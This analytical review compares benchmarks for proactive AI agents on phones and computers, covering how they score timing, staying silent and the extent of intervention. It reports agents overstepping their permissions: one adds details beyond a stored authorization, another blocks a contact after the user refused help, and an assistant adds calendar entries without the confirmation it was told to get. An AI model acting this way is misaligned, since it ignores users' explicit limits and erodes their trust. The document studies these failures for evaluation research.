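Chai and colleagues designed PIRA-Bench to test whether agents can pick out a user's intents from a cluttered stream of screenshots and keep quiet when there are none. It has 100 trajectories from phones and desktop computers, averaging about 32 screenshots each. Every trajectory comes with three user profiles, so an agent can be tested on the same screens for different users.

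The trajectories often mix several tasks. For example, a user chats with a friend about a weekend meal, switches to course materials and then goes back to the chat. The agent should suggest booking the restaurant, adding the meal to the calendar and summarizing the materials. Chai and colleagues also added noise to every trajectory, such as irrelevant app switches, idle screens and aimless browsing. Some trajectories contain only noise, and for those the agent should suggest nothing. The researchers don't say how many trajectories are like this.

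To produce the reference answers, three people separately inferred the user's intents from the screenshots and the profile. The researchers kept an intent if at least two of the three had named it. If no intent passed, the reference answer is the empty set. It can also be empty when a profile rules out every task the screens suggest. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the agent's suggestions with the reference answers and checks that the suggestions suit the profile.

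The noise-only trajectories are simple cases for staying silent, because nothing on the screen calls for help. A chat in which Ben tells Ana "I'll book" is harder. It contains many clues that a table needs booking, but Ana doesn't need to do it because Ben will. An agent could learn to ignore aimless scrolling and still offer to book a table for her.

### PIRF's list of unfinished tasks

Chai and colleagues also built an agent, PIRF, as a baseline for others to beat. PIRF gives an ordinary multimodal model a memory containing the user's profile and a list of tasks that she seems to have in progress. At each new screenshot, the model receives this memory along with the ten most recent screenshots and its own reasoning about them. It then chooses one of four actions:

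- **CREATE** adds a new task to the list.
- **RESUME** returns to a task that the user had left.
- **UPDATE** adds detail to the current task.
- **IDLE** ignores the screen as noise.

In Ana's case, PIRF might create a dinner task when Ben names the restaurant and a second task when she opens her lecture notes. It would resume the dinner task when she returns to the chat and update it when she agrees to Saturday at seven. If she then scrolled through videos, it should choose IDLE. At every step, the model also deletes tasks that the user has changed or abandoned, so it should delete the dinner task if Ben called off the dinner.

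For comparison, the researchers tested the same models without this memory, giving them ten screenshots at a time. They told the models to remember what they saw and make suggestions only after the last screenshot.

### Calculating the score

For each trajectory with at least one reference answer, Chai and colleagues calculate an F1 score from the agent's suggestions, then average these scores. For the empty trajectories, they count the average number of suggestions per trajectory, which they call FPS, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1 using the natural logarithm:

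FPS_norm = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + FPS))

Final score = average F1 × FPS_norm

Suppose a small test has four trajectories, two of them empty. In the first non-empty one, the reference answers are a restaurant booking and a calendar entry. The agent suggests both, plus a taxi, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.80. In the second, the only reference answer is to summarize some lecture notes. The agent suggests that and two useless things, so its F1 is 0.50. These two scores average 0.65.

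The agent makes three suggestions in one empty trajectory and one in the other, so FPS is 2 and FPS_norm is 1 / (1 + ln 3), or 0.477. The final score is 0.65 × 0.477 = 0.31, which PIRA-Bench would report as a percentage, 31.0. Without the four suggestions in the empty trajectories, the score would have been 65.0.

### Results on PIRA-Bench

Chai and colleagues don't report FPS itself, but one can recover it by inverting the formula:

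FPS = exp(1/FPS_norm − 1) − 1

The fourth column of this table contains the results of that calculation.

| Who was tested | Average F1 | FPS_norm | False suggestions per empty trajectory | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.89 | 96.23 | 0.04 | 90.35 |
| Seed-1.8 with PIRF | 55.71 | 50.36 | 1.7 | 28.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with PIRF | 56.58 | 45.39 | 2.3 | 25.68 |
| GPT-5.2 with PIRF | 54.68 | 43.90 | 2.6 | 24.00 |
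| Qwen3.5-Plus with PIRF | 49.87 | 47.60 | 2.0 | 23.73 |
| Seed-1.8 alone | 47.68 | 48.85 | 1.8 | 23.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.08 | 49.61 | 1.8 | 22.36 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus alone | 46.58 | 45.46 | 2.3 | 21.18 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 40.75 | 31.31 | 8.0 | 12.76 |

GPT-5.2 alone found 83% of the intents, close to the 90% that people found, but only 32% of its suggestions were right. It also made about eight suggestions per empty trajectory, or one for every four screenshots if those trajectories are of average length. In a different test, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of the responses human annotators rejected gave help too early or went too far.

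PIRF raised every model's final score and cut GPT-5.2's false suggestions in empty trajectories by two-thirds. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's false suggestions rose from 1.8 to 2.3, and its final score rose only because its gain in F1 outweighed that increase. PIRF queries the model at every screenshot, which gives the model many more opportunities to create a task.

To measure the effect of the noise, the researchers removed it from the trajectories that contained intents and ran PIRF again. GPT-5.2's precision was 92.2% without noise and 50.5% with it, while its recall stayed at about 84%. The other three models lost 31 to 40 points of precision with noise. Chai and colleagues suspect that the more capable models respond to noise by lowering their threshold for inferring an intent, which makes them less likely to miss one.

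A simpler explanation is that models have more chances to be wrong in a longer trajectory. Removing the noise also shortened the trajectories, so the experiment can't separate the effects of distracting content and length. The researchers could test this by replacing the noise with an equal number of blank or repeated screens. Either way, the models interpreted the relevant screens well but had trouble ignoring the rest.

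### Is the logarithm too lenient?

Chai and colleagues chose the logarithm to penalize the first false suggestions heavily without driving the scores of moderately noisy models close to zero. The first false suggestion per empty trajectory lowers FPS_norm from 100 to 59, while an increase from eight to nine lowers it by only one point.

This is partly reasonable, because a ninth bad suggestion won't bother a user who has already switched the agent off. But an agent she has switched off is no use to her, and it still keeps 31% of its F1 under the formula. An agent with an F1 of 95% that made 20 suggestions in every empty trajectory would score 23.5, slightly more than Seed-1.8 alone, which made fewer than two.

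A stricter formula, 1 / (1 + FPS), would change the ranking. GPT-5.2 with PIRF would drop from 24.0 to about 15.2, behind Seed-1.8 alone (16.7) and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (16.3). Seed-1.8 with PIRF would stay first with 20.8. The logarithm is therefore too lenient for comparing an accurate but noisy agent with a less accurate, quieter one. The choice of formula makes little difference to the main finding, because people would still score about 90.

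Neither formula accounts for how often the user needs nothing. Suppose nine out of ten stretches of phone use contain no intents and the tenth contains two. Across the ten, Seed-1.8 with PIRF would make about 1.5 right suggestions, along with about 1.4 wrong ones in the stretch with intents and 15 in the others. Only about one suggestion in twelve would be right, although its precision on PIRA-Bench is 52%.

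### Agents that never speak and agents that always do

A quick way to check a scoring rule is to apply it to two agents that use no judgment. One never makes a suggestion, and the other makes one at every opportunity.

| Test and measure | Never suggests | Always suggests |
|---|---|---|
| FingerTip 20K, success rate | 0% | No penalty |
| ProactiveMobile, false trigger rate | 0%, a perfect result | 100% |
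| ProAgentBench, F1 for timing | 0% | About 67% |
| PIRA-Bench, final score | 0 | Up to 59 |
| Ana's 200 decision points, time saved | 0 | −350 seconds |

On ProAgentBench, an agent that always speaks has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. Most of the untrained models that Tang and colleagues tested scored between 66% and 71%, so their F1 scores are little evidence that they can identify when to speak. Training helped. Llama 3.1 8B reached 78.5% after training on 741 real cases, compared with 70.2% after training on the same number of cases written by a language model.

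ProactiveBench has a similar weakness. *PRISM* reports that GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 100%, a precision of 35.3% and an accuracy of 36.1%. These figures imply that it correctly stayed silent in only about 1% of all cases, yet its F1 was 52%.

PIRA-Bench correctly gives the silent agent a final score of zero, because it multiplies by an F1 of zero. It is less successful with an agent that always speaks. An agent that made exactly one suggestion in every trajectory, empty or not, would have an FPS_norm of 59, higher than any model in the table. It would then need an average F1 of only 47.5% to beat the best final score, and all four models exceeded that with PIRF. Such an agent could therefore come first. Chai and colleagues could fix this by also reporting the percentage of empty trajectories in which an agent stayed silent, which would be 0% for this agent.

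The last row of the table uses the figures from Ana's card. The agent that always speaks would save her 600 seconds and waste 950, even if all 10 of its useful suggestions were right. An agent that never speaks saves and wastes nothing, so it is a natural zero point. Fu and colleagues use it this way in one of their measures. They subtract penalties for false alarms and missed help from the benefit and compare the result with constant silence, so an agent with a negative score would be worse than no agent.

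### Why people score 94% here and 30% on FingerTip 20K

People reached an average F1 of 94% on PIRA-Bench, but Yang and colleagues found that they correctly guessed only 30.3% of users' intents on FingerTip 20K. Some of the gap comes from the screenshots, since people saw about 32 on PIRA-Bench and the annotators on FingerTip 20K saw none. PIRA-Bench also gives partial credit and can have several reference answers per trajectory.

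The larger difference is where the reference answers come from. On FingerTip 20K, a guess is right if it matches what the user wrote down and then did, while on PIRA-Bench it is right if it matches what other people inferred from the same screens. If nine out of ten observers of Ana's chat would suggest booking a table, but only three out of ten users in her position would book one next, then suggesting the booking will usually be right on PIRA-Bench and usually wrong on FingerTip 20K.

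The two-out-of-three rule makes agreement even easier. If each annotator independently names an intent with probability q, the chance that it becomes a reference answer is 3q² − 2q³. An intent that nine in ten people would name has a 97% chance of being kept, compared with 3% for one that only one in ten would think of, such as renewing Ana's passport. The rule removes most of the cases in which observers would disagree, including some of the most valuable suggestions.

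The human scores show only that people agree with one another about what the screens suggest, but Chai and colleagues conclude from them that people have an "almost flawless ability" to tell real goals from noise. The researchers also don't say how many people they tested, or whether any of those people had helped write the reference answers.

Agreement between observers is still a sensible standard for when to stay silent. If almost everyone who looks at a screen sees no reason to offer help, the user will probably find a card pointless too. The human score also shows that the task can be done with the information provided, though people took 15 to 20 times as long as the models. Unpredictable users could partly explain a low score on FingerTip 20K, but they can't explain a model's score of 28 here.

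Neither human score measures how often people would want the help an observer offers. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*. A researcher posing as an AI assistant watched 14 people explore a website of public data, listened to them think aloud and chose when to step in. Even though the researcher could see the screen and hear their thoughts, the participants took up the help in only 38 of 70 cases (54%). This figure is rough because the study was meant to collect design ideas, and the researcher's offers may not have been the best possible.

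Khan and colleagues then built an assistant called SpotMe and showed 16 people some of the moments when it had considered helping but decided not to, along with its reasons. Participants could then disagree with decisions they would otherwise never have noticed. A benchmark could build its test cases for staying silent the same way, by asking the phone's user whether she would have wanted the suggestion.

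## When to step in and how far to go

When Ana dismisses a card about Saturday's dinner, the agent may have chosen a bad moment, or it may have done too much or too little. A test that marks suggestions only as right or wrong would record all three as the same failure, although each needs a different fix.

In *HALO* (Pei et al., October 2026), human annotators decide whether an unacceptable response came too early (premature) or too late (belated), and whether it did too little (insufficient) or too much (excessive).

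### How HALO replays a scenario

HALO simulates the apps and records of 50 people. Each person has email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet, a small database and a few text files. Each also has eight scenarios, two for each of four kinds of need. A dependency is something missing that the person will need later, such as a valid passport for a trip. In a blockage, the person has started something and can't continue, for example because the bank keeps rejecting a payment. A risk is a bad outcome that hasn't happened yet, and an opportunity is a benefit the person can ignore without losing anything.

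Each of the 400 scenarios has four to six events, such as an incoming message or a new calendar entry. The test software plays the first event and lets the agent respond. It then resets everything and plays the first two events, then the first three, and so on. This produces 2,160 decision points, and what the agent does at one doesn't affect the others.

The agent can't decide what to do from the events alone and has to look up at least one fact in the database or the files. For example, a calendar entry shows an upcoming trip, the database lists the supplies needed for it, and a file sets out who may approve purchases. Those records might justify reminding the user to buy the supplies but not ordering them. The agent can look things up any number of times before it gives one command or decides to do nothing.

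A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scenarios. Its instructions required each scenario to have at least one point where help would be too early and a later point where it would be too late. Two people then checked every scenario, a third settled some of their disagreements, and 111 scenarios went back for revision.

### Four levels of intervention

Pei and colleagues sort responses by how far the agent goes:

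| Level | What the agent does | Example commands | With Ana's dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, observation | Looks things up or does nothing | Read an email, search files | Reads the chat and shows nothing |
| 1, attention | Points something out to the user | Notify the user, create a reminder | Tells her that the table isn't booked |
| 2, preparation | Gets something ready without committing her | Draft an email or a calendar event | Drafts a message to the restaurant |
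| 3, execution | Changes her commitments or affects other people | Send a message, pay, delete an event | Books the table |

A higher level isn't better in itself. If Ana hasn't answered Ben yet, the right level is 0.

Ten models each produced two responses per scenario, for a total of 8,000. One of 20 annotators judged each response after seeing the events so far, what the agent had looked up and what it did. Annotators accepted silence when the agent was right to hold back and otherwise labeled it inaction. When they rejected an intervention, they answered separate questions about its timing and its extent.

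### Which responses annotators accepted

Acceptability, the share of responses that annotators accepted, ranged from 30.38% to 72.88%. All the figures in this table are percentages of a model's 800 responses:

| Model | Stayed silent | Premature | Belated | Insufficient | Excessive | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.13 | 10.50 | 3.75 | 2.63 | 7.00 | 72.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.75 | 10.88 | 3.88 | 2.00 | 8.38 | 69.75 |
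| Grok 4.7 | 3.63 | 21.38 | 6.88 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 65.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.63 | 24.25 | 8.25 | 7.50 | 16.13 | 56.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.88 | 27.63 | 6.13 | 4.63 | 19.25 | 55.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.38 | 25.38 | 7.88 | 5.50 | 19.75 | 55.13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.88 | 23.88 | 7.75 | 5.75 | 18.25 | 54.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.50 | 26.25 | 9.38 | 10.63 | 14.75 | 51.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.63 | 22.50 | 7.75 | 13.00 | 11.75 | 41.50 |
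| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.00 | 27.75 | 13.75 | 17.38 | 17.25 | 30.38 |

The gap of three points between the top two models could be due to chance.

Scores near the bottom of the table are worse than they look, because an agent that never did anything would score at least about 25%. Annotators accepted Claude Opus 5.5's silence at 200 of the 800 decision points. The inactive agent might well score a third, since Qwen3.8-27B stepped in at all but three decision points and annotators found a third of its responses mistimed. GPT-OSS-20B's score is in the same range.

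Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 2,188 (61.20%) were premature, excessive or both. Pei and colleagues call this over-proactivity and conclude that it is the main way proactive agents fail. But part of the result is probably due to the test scenarios containing more decision points that are too early than too late. Across all models, premature responses were almost three times as common as belated ones. The ratio was about the same for Qwen3.8-27B, which steps in at nearly every decision point and so can hardly be favoring early ones.

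The models' silence rates are better evidence of over-proactivity. Seven of the ten stayed silent in 5% of their responses or fewer, although silence was often the right choice.

### When a model steps in more often

Pei and colleagues compared two Gemini models at the same 623 decision points to see what happens when a model is more active. The same annotator judged both models at each point. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of stepping in was 28.89 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but its acceptability was 14.77 points lower. Extra help that annotators accepted raised its acceptability by 5.94 points, while having fewer acceptable silences lowered it by 20.71 points.

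Two Qwen models showed the opposite pattern at 201 shared decision points. Qwen3.8-27B stepped in at a rate 27.36 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B, and its acceptability was 14.43 points higher. Qwen3.5-9B more often did too little or nothing, so it had more to gain from stepping in.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of intervening more, because the models differ in other ways too. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.2 rounds of lookups per response, compared with 1.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran an average of 16.7 commands to check the records before each of its 182 acceptable silences, slightly more than the 14.7 before each of its 401 acceptable interventions.

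Agents also tended to give better reminders when they had looked things up. Annotators accepted 59.0% of level 1 responses when the agent had read a record or file, and 40.8% when it hadn't. Some of this gap arises because stronger models look things up more often. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same decision points and allowed for differences between models, a gap of about nine percentage points remained.

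The overall score also doesn't show the tradeoff between more help and fewer mistakes. Grok 4.7 made 500 acceptable interventions and 271 unacceptable ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made 401 and 158. Flash ranks higher because HALO gives an acceptable silence the same credit as acceptable help. By the cost-benefit threshold for interruptions, Grok could still be the better assistant if its mistakes were cards that Ana could dismiss in five seconds, but it would be the worse one if they were bookings she had to cancel.

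### The right moment but the wrong amount

Annotators rejected 991 interventions that they considered well timed. Of the 623 reminders and other level 1 responses in this group, 52.81% did too little. Of the 312 executions, 76.28% did too much. Every model showed the same pattern.

In one household scenario, a panel is stuck. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on an instruction not to pry it and explained how to request a technician. GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact for a repair service. Both responses were reminders at the same decision point, but the annotator accepted only Flash's.

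When agents carried out an action, they more often went wrong by exceeding the user's permission. In a family scenario, a stored authorization lets the agent send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both looked up this restriction before sending their messages. Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message excessive.

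The extra details made an otherwise correct action unacceptable because the permission covered only two words, though such details would improve most messages. Recording the level of intervention wouldn't reveal the problem, since both models sent a message (level 3). A judge who didn't know about the restriction might prefer Claude's version because it is more informative.

In about three-quarters of the cases where a model carried out a task at the right time but should have done less, another model had produced an acceptable reminder or draft at the same decision point. A smaller step would therefore often have been enough, though the model that went too far may not have been able to produce it.

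### What HALO leaves out

Every HALO scenario is built around a need, so an agent should stay silent mainly when it is too early or too late to help. A chat in which Ben says "I'll book" and Ana never needs to do anything wouldn't fit the design. The four kinds of need are also equally common in HALO, though they may not be in real life. An acceptability of 73% therefore doesn't mean that users would welcome 73% of an agent's interventions on a real phone.

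Only one annotator judged each response, and Pei and colleagues don't report how often two annotators would have agreed. The two people who checked the scenarios voted differently on 170 of the 400, which suggests such judgments are difficult. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, because the same annotator judged all the models' responses to a given scenario. The annotators also had similar backgrounds, so other people might disagree with them about what is helpful and what is intrusive.

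Small language models can't yet replace the annotators. Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 7,600 of the judged responses, which raised its accuracy at predicting the verdict from 48.5% to 56.0%. But after training, it got the verdict, timing and extent all correct in only 22.75% of cases, down from 33.75%.

HALO's agents read events as structured records rather than screenshots and reply with app commands, so HALO tests their judgment without testing whether they can read a screen. A device agent would first have to recognize from the screen that Ana had agreed to dinner, and it could fail there before it had to decide when to step in.

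The resets between decision points also prevent HALO from measuring lasting effects. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to read logs of an assistant's behavior over a simulated week. In one log, a user who takes a language class tells the assistant to get her confirmation before adding anything to her calendar. The assistant gets her confirmation on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a review session and a reminder without asking. Both entries are correct and cause no conflict.

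When an assistant acted properly, then overstepped, then acted properly again, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end on a five-point scale. The return to good behavior didn't fully restore trust, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). They were reading about somebody else's assistant and might react more or less strongly to their own. HALO, however, would count the mistake on day 4 as one rejected response, with no effect on how the user receives the next one.

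Oh and colleagues also had language models rate how much users would trust various agents. Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preferred level of intervention only 52.4% of the time, but the judges still gave it 4.60 out of 5 for perceived competence. Across all runs, their trust ratings correlated with the quality of the work (0.70). These results are a good reason to have people judge how far an agent should go.

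### ProAgentBench and the moment someone asks for help

Benchmarks made from recordings can be based on needs people actually had. For ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues took the needs from their 28,528 recorded events of computer use. A program saved a screenshot every second, and a model that can read images used the screenshots to identify the events in which someone was using an AI system and to extract the person's questions.

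In the timing part of the test, the model sees the previous five minutes of events and predicts, yes or no, whether the user wants help. The content part covers only the moments when the user turned to an AI system. The model must name the kind of request, such as information lookup or coding, and write something close to the user's actual question.

In the timing part of the test, most untrained models offered help far too often. Telling them to reason step by step mainly changed how often they offered it. Llama 3.1 8B went from detecting 86% of the needs to detecting 99%, but only half of its offers came when help was wanted, the same share it would get by always offering help. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 94% to 17% of needs detected. Tang and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often turned to problems the user might have later instead of what she needed at that moment.

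The untrained models did poorly on content too, with the best one naming the right kind of request 38.2% of the time. Information lookup made up 35.1% of all recorded requests, so if the test cases had a similar mix, a model that always guessed "information lookup" would have scored about 35%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

When Tang and colleagues gave the models a graph of each user's habits, built from earlier sessions, average timing accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.1%, and average accuracy in predicting the kind of request rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. Training on real cases, which had improved Llama's timing more than training on invented ones, also raised its accuracy in predicting the kind of request from 32.3% to 42.1%, compared with 34.8% after training on invented cases.

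Real cases may be better for teaching timing because language models don't reproduce how tightly real requests cluster. Tang and colleagues measured this clustering with a burstiness score, which is close to 1 for tight clusters and 0 for requests that arrive at random. The real requests scored 0.787. When a language model predicted at which of the same moments a user would ask for help, the score was 0.166.

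ProAgentBench can't distinguish help that comes too early from help that comes too late, because its only timing answers are yes and no. The moment someone opens a chatbot is also a questionable standard for when help is wanted. A student who struggled with a spreadsheet formula for four minutes before opening a chatbot might have welcomed help after two. If the test included that earlier moment, an agent that offered the formula then would be marked wrong. The test also doesn't cover how far an agent should go, since the model only writes text.

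### Time windows in ProActor and ProEvent

A range of acceptable times would be a fairer standard than a single moment. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, collected such ranges from 89 people who had just chatted in groups of two to four. The participants wrote messages that an AI could usefully have added to their chat, such as hotel prices for a trip. Each group member then marked the best point for each message and the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable. The whole group chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone accepted.

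Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, build time windows automatically. Their data come from customer-service chats and conversations about mortgages, in which an agent can propose software actions such as pulling up an account. A language model reads the whole conversation and marks, turn by turn, when each action is ready, meaning that all the information it requires is available. The turns marked as ready form the action's window. The timing score is then

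Timing score = proposed actions whose window has not yet closed / all proposed actions

The timing score gives credit even to an action that comes long before its window opens, so it can't detect a premature suggestion. A separate measure, the fault trigger rate, is meant to penalize actions that the agent declares ready outside the reference windows.

The windows are uncertain because the model that marks them is given the whole conversation, including how it ends. It might mark Ana's table as ready to book only because she says yes later. Ding and colleagues argue that hindsight makes the labels better, and the windows did match what the human customer-service workers did more closely than windows made without it. The window had opened by the time the worker acted in 87% of cases, but at least one turn earlier in only 43%, so there was often no room to act before the worker did. Nearly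 half of the windows were for actions that no worker ever took, which could be labeling errors or missed chances to help.

After training on these windows, a small model got a timing score of 0.25 on the customer-service chats. The best untrained model, a version of Claude Sonnet 4, got 0.23. The trained model's score varied by about 0.03 between training checkpoints, so its lead may not be real. It also had a higher fault trigger rate (10.9% against 6.3%).

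ProEvent, the test in which an agent keeps a timetable up to date from chats, has much narrower windows. Li and colleagues divide the chats into fixed time steps, and the agent must record a change in the same step in which the plan changes. They report two error rates:

False detection rate = steps that need no change but get one / all steps that need no change

Missed need rate = steps that need a change but get none / all steps that need a change

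DeepSeek-V3.2 altered the timetable in 96.5% of the steps that needed no change, GPT-5.1 did so in 24.0%, and people never did. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason about whether a response was necessary lowered its rate to 26.5%. Reasoning may have worked better here than on ProAgentBench because people in a chat usually say that a plan has changed, whereas a screen rarely shows that somebody wants help.

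Models also posted too early in the group chats. Wang and colleagues gave them the finished messages and asked when to post each one. When the models could see the whole chat, they chose a turn that at least one participant accepted 92.7% of the time. When they had to decide as the chat unfolded, this fell to 50.5%. They posted earlier than any participant would have accepted in 46.4% of cases, and later than any would have accepted in 1.0%. People who hadn't taken part in the chats were also too early in 39.7% of cases.

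Some of this earliness comes from having to decide again at every turn. If a message's window opens after 22 turns, and a model has just a 3% chance of posting it at each turn before then, the probability that it posts too early is

1 − 0.97²² ≈ 49%

An agent that watches Ana's phone all day has many more than 22 chances to speak too soon. The models' reasoning didn't help them wait. Of their explanations for posting a message, 92.8% gave only its relevance as a reason, and 0.14% considered whether a later moment might be better.

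### Scoring a suggestion that is right but late

Suppose Ben proposes the restaurant and the time at 12:57, Ana accepts at 1:00, and she opens the booking app herself at 1:06. A card offering the right table is useful between 1:00 and 1:06, and the agent shows it at 1:04.

Under ProEvent's rule, the late card counts as two mistakes. Say the test covers ten steps of two minutes each, and only the step that starts at 1:00 needs action. The agent does nothing in that step, so its missed need rate is 100%. It then acts in one of the nine steps that need no action, so its false detection rate is 11%. An agent that never showed a card would have the same missed need rate and a false detection rate of 0%, so the test would rank it above the agent that made Ana a useful offer.

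ProActor would give the card full credit for timing because the window is still open. A HALO annotator would probably accept it too. Neither test would distinguish this card from one that appeared the moment Ana agreed.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, use a score that falls gradually. They study assistants that watch through a head-mounted camera and talk someone through a physical task, such as making coffee. For help that nobody asked for, the score is highest when there is enough evidence that the person needs it, and it reaches zero when the help is no longer useful. If E is the time when the evidence is sufficient and L is the time when the window closes, the score for help at time t, from E until L, is

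s(t) = √cos( (π/2) × (t − E) / (L − E) )

Four of the six minutes have passed for Ana's card, so its score is √cos(60°), or 0.71. The score would be 0.98 after one minute and 0.51 after five.

Help can also earn partial credit before the evidence is complete. If F is the time of the first sign that it may be necessary, the score from F until E is

s(t) = 1 − 0.7 × ( (E − t) / (E − F) )²

Taking Ben's proposal at 12:57 as the first sign, a card at 12:58 would score 0.69. The four tests would treat the same card as follows, assuming that the agent shows it only once:

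| Card appears | ProEvent's rule | ProActor's timing score | HALO's likely verdict | FLUID's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:58, before Ana answers | False detection and missed need | Credit | Premature | 0.69 |
| 1:00, as she accepts | Correct | Credit | Acceptable | 1.00 |
| 1:04 | Missed need and false detection | Credit | Acceptable | 0.71 |
| 1:08, after she opens the app | Missed need and false detection | No credit | Belated | 0 |

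A score that falls gradually as an instruction moves away from the best moment seems to match human judgment better than one that only records whether the instruction falls inside a time window. Zhao and colleagues had three researchers rate how appropriate each of 79 spoken instructions would be at six different moments. A score that fell in a straight line on either side of the best moment had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, compared with 0.65 for the window score. A curved version of the gradual score came even closer to the actual ratings.

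The exact curve may not suit phones. Someone making coffee loses little if an instruction comes slightly early, but a card that offers to book a table before Ana has answered Ben could embarrass her, and 0.69 seems generous for that. A benchmark for device agents would need its own curve, which could be fitted by showing phone users the same card at several points in their own recorded chats and asking them to rate it at each point.

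## Tests in which a simulated user can accept or refuse

If an agent offers to book Ana's table, its next step should depend on whether she accepts, refuses or rereads Ben's message. A recording can't test this, because the taps in it stay the same whatever the agent proposes. It can't show whether the agent would have asked before booking, stopped after a refusal or booked correctly once she agreed. HALO lets agents act on simulated apps, but no user responds to them.

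Testing these abilities requires a user who reacts to the agent. Most researchers simulate this user because people are slow and expensive, and they react differently from one another.

### How KnowU-Bench works

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines a user simulator with an emulated Pixel 8 phone. The phone has 23 apps, including imitations of Chinese shopping and food-delivery apps that report every order to the test software. Of the 192 tasks, 42 are complete commands like those in AndroidWorld. In the 86 personalized tasks, the command is vague ("order lunch for me today") and the right result depends on the user's tastes. In the 64 proactive tasks, nobody asks for anything specific.

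The benchmark has four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each has a log of past phone activity and a profile that lists habits, preferences and contacts. A language model wrote each log to fit the profile, and people reviewed the logs. Only the simulator sees the profile, and only the agent sees the log. For example, the researcher's profile includes a rule that he checks two websites for new papers every morning. The agent has to work this out from dated entries showing him reading papers at 8:31 one day and 8:35 the next. In the main test, the logs also contain irrelevant entries such as advertisements and accidental taps.

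A proactive task runs as follows:

1. The test software restores the phone to a saved state, sets the clock and creates a situation, such as an incoming text message.
2. The agent receives the log, the time, the place and the current screen. Its instructions name no task and tell it to act, ask first or stay silent.
3. If the agent asks, the simulator (GPT-4o) consults the profile and accepts or refuses.
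4. After a yes, the agent has to carry out the task by operating the apps. After a no, it has to leave the matter alone.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a later phone benchmark, also hides the user's profile, shows the agent her history and lets it ask her questions.

### The same trigger for four users

KnowU-Bench's 64 proactive tasks pair each of 16 situations with all four users. In one situation, a text arrives from an unknown number: "Hi, this is Bob, my new number." The agent should update the contact for a user who always does so, but it should do nothing for the developer, who has no such habit. Since no fixed response is right for both users, the agent has to learn from the log which kind of user it is dealing with.

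The habits in the profile also limit what can count as help. If Ana were one of the four users, a reminder to renew her passport would probably be a false trigger, because renewing a passport isn't a habit. Like Act2Intention, KnowU-Bench therefore tests whether an agent can take over routines, but it also requires the agent to get permission and do the work.

### Scoring actions and refusals

A program checks whatever it can verify, such as whether the agent messaged the right person, placed the order or set the alarm for the right time. An LLM judge handles matters of taste. When the student asks the agent to get some money from his mother, the judge checks that the text message is casual and full of emoji and that the agent didn't phone her. Some personalized tasks combine the two:

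Score = λ × program's score + (1 − λ) × judge's score

The weight λ is lower for tasks that depend more on the user's preferences. A task counts as a success only if its score is above 0.99. With λ at 0.4, an agent that passed every programmed check and got 0.8 from the judge would score 0.88 and fail. This cutoff is partly why Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.79 on the personalized tasks but succeeded on only 44% of them.

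The program also checks the agent's actions for anything unsafe done after a refusal. In one run, the agent asked the developer whether it should deal with Bob's text, and he said no. The agent then decided that the message was spam and blocked Bob's number. Checking only the final answer might have missed this, since the agent did ask permission and didn't save the contact.

Chen and colleagues report how often each agent stopped after a refusal. The largest Qwen model stopped 75.0% of the time and a smaller one 83.3%. These figures could come from as few as four and six refusals, respectively, so they are weak evidence that the models differ. The measure also can't detect an agent that acts without asking, because such an agent never receives a refusal.

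### KnowU-Bench results

The table combines the easy and hard tasks of each type, which the researchers report separately.

| Model | Complete commands | Personalized tasks | Proactive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 44% | 69% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 28% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55% | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48% | 14% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 5% | 66% |

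According to the paper's abstract, agents that do well on explicit commands fall below 50% when they have to infer preferences or decide whether to step in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls below 50% on the personalized tasks but not on the proactive ones.

The researchers went through all of Claude's failures by hand. In two-thirds of the 48 personalized tasks it failed, Claude hadn't asked the user enough. It averaged only 0.4 questions per task, though Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and did worse. Claude also failed 20 proactive tasks. In 12 it stepped in when it shouldn't have, in 4 it did nothing when it should have acted, in 3 it had trouble operating an app, and in 1 it ignored a refusal.

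These counts also allow an estimate of how many tasks call for action. The 4 passive failures and 3 app failures presumably happened when Claude should have acted. Claude handled 70.8% of such tasks correctly, which fits 7 failures in 24 tasks. That leaves 40 of the 64 proactive tasks in which the agent should hold back, so an agent that never did anything would pass about 62.5%.

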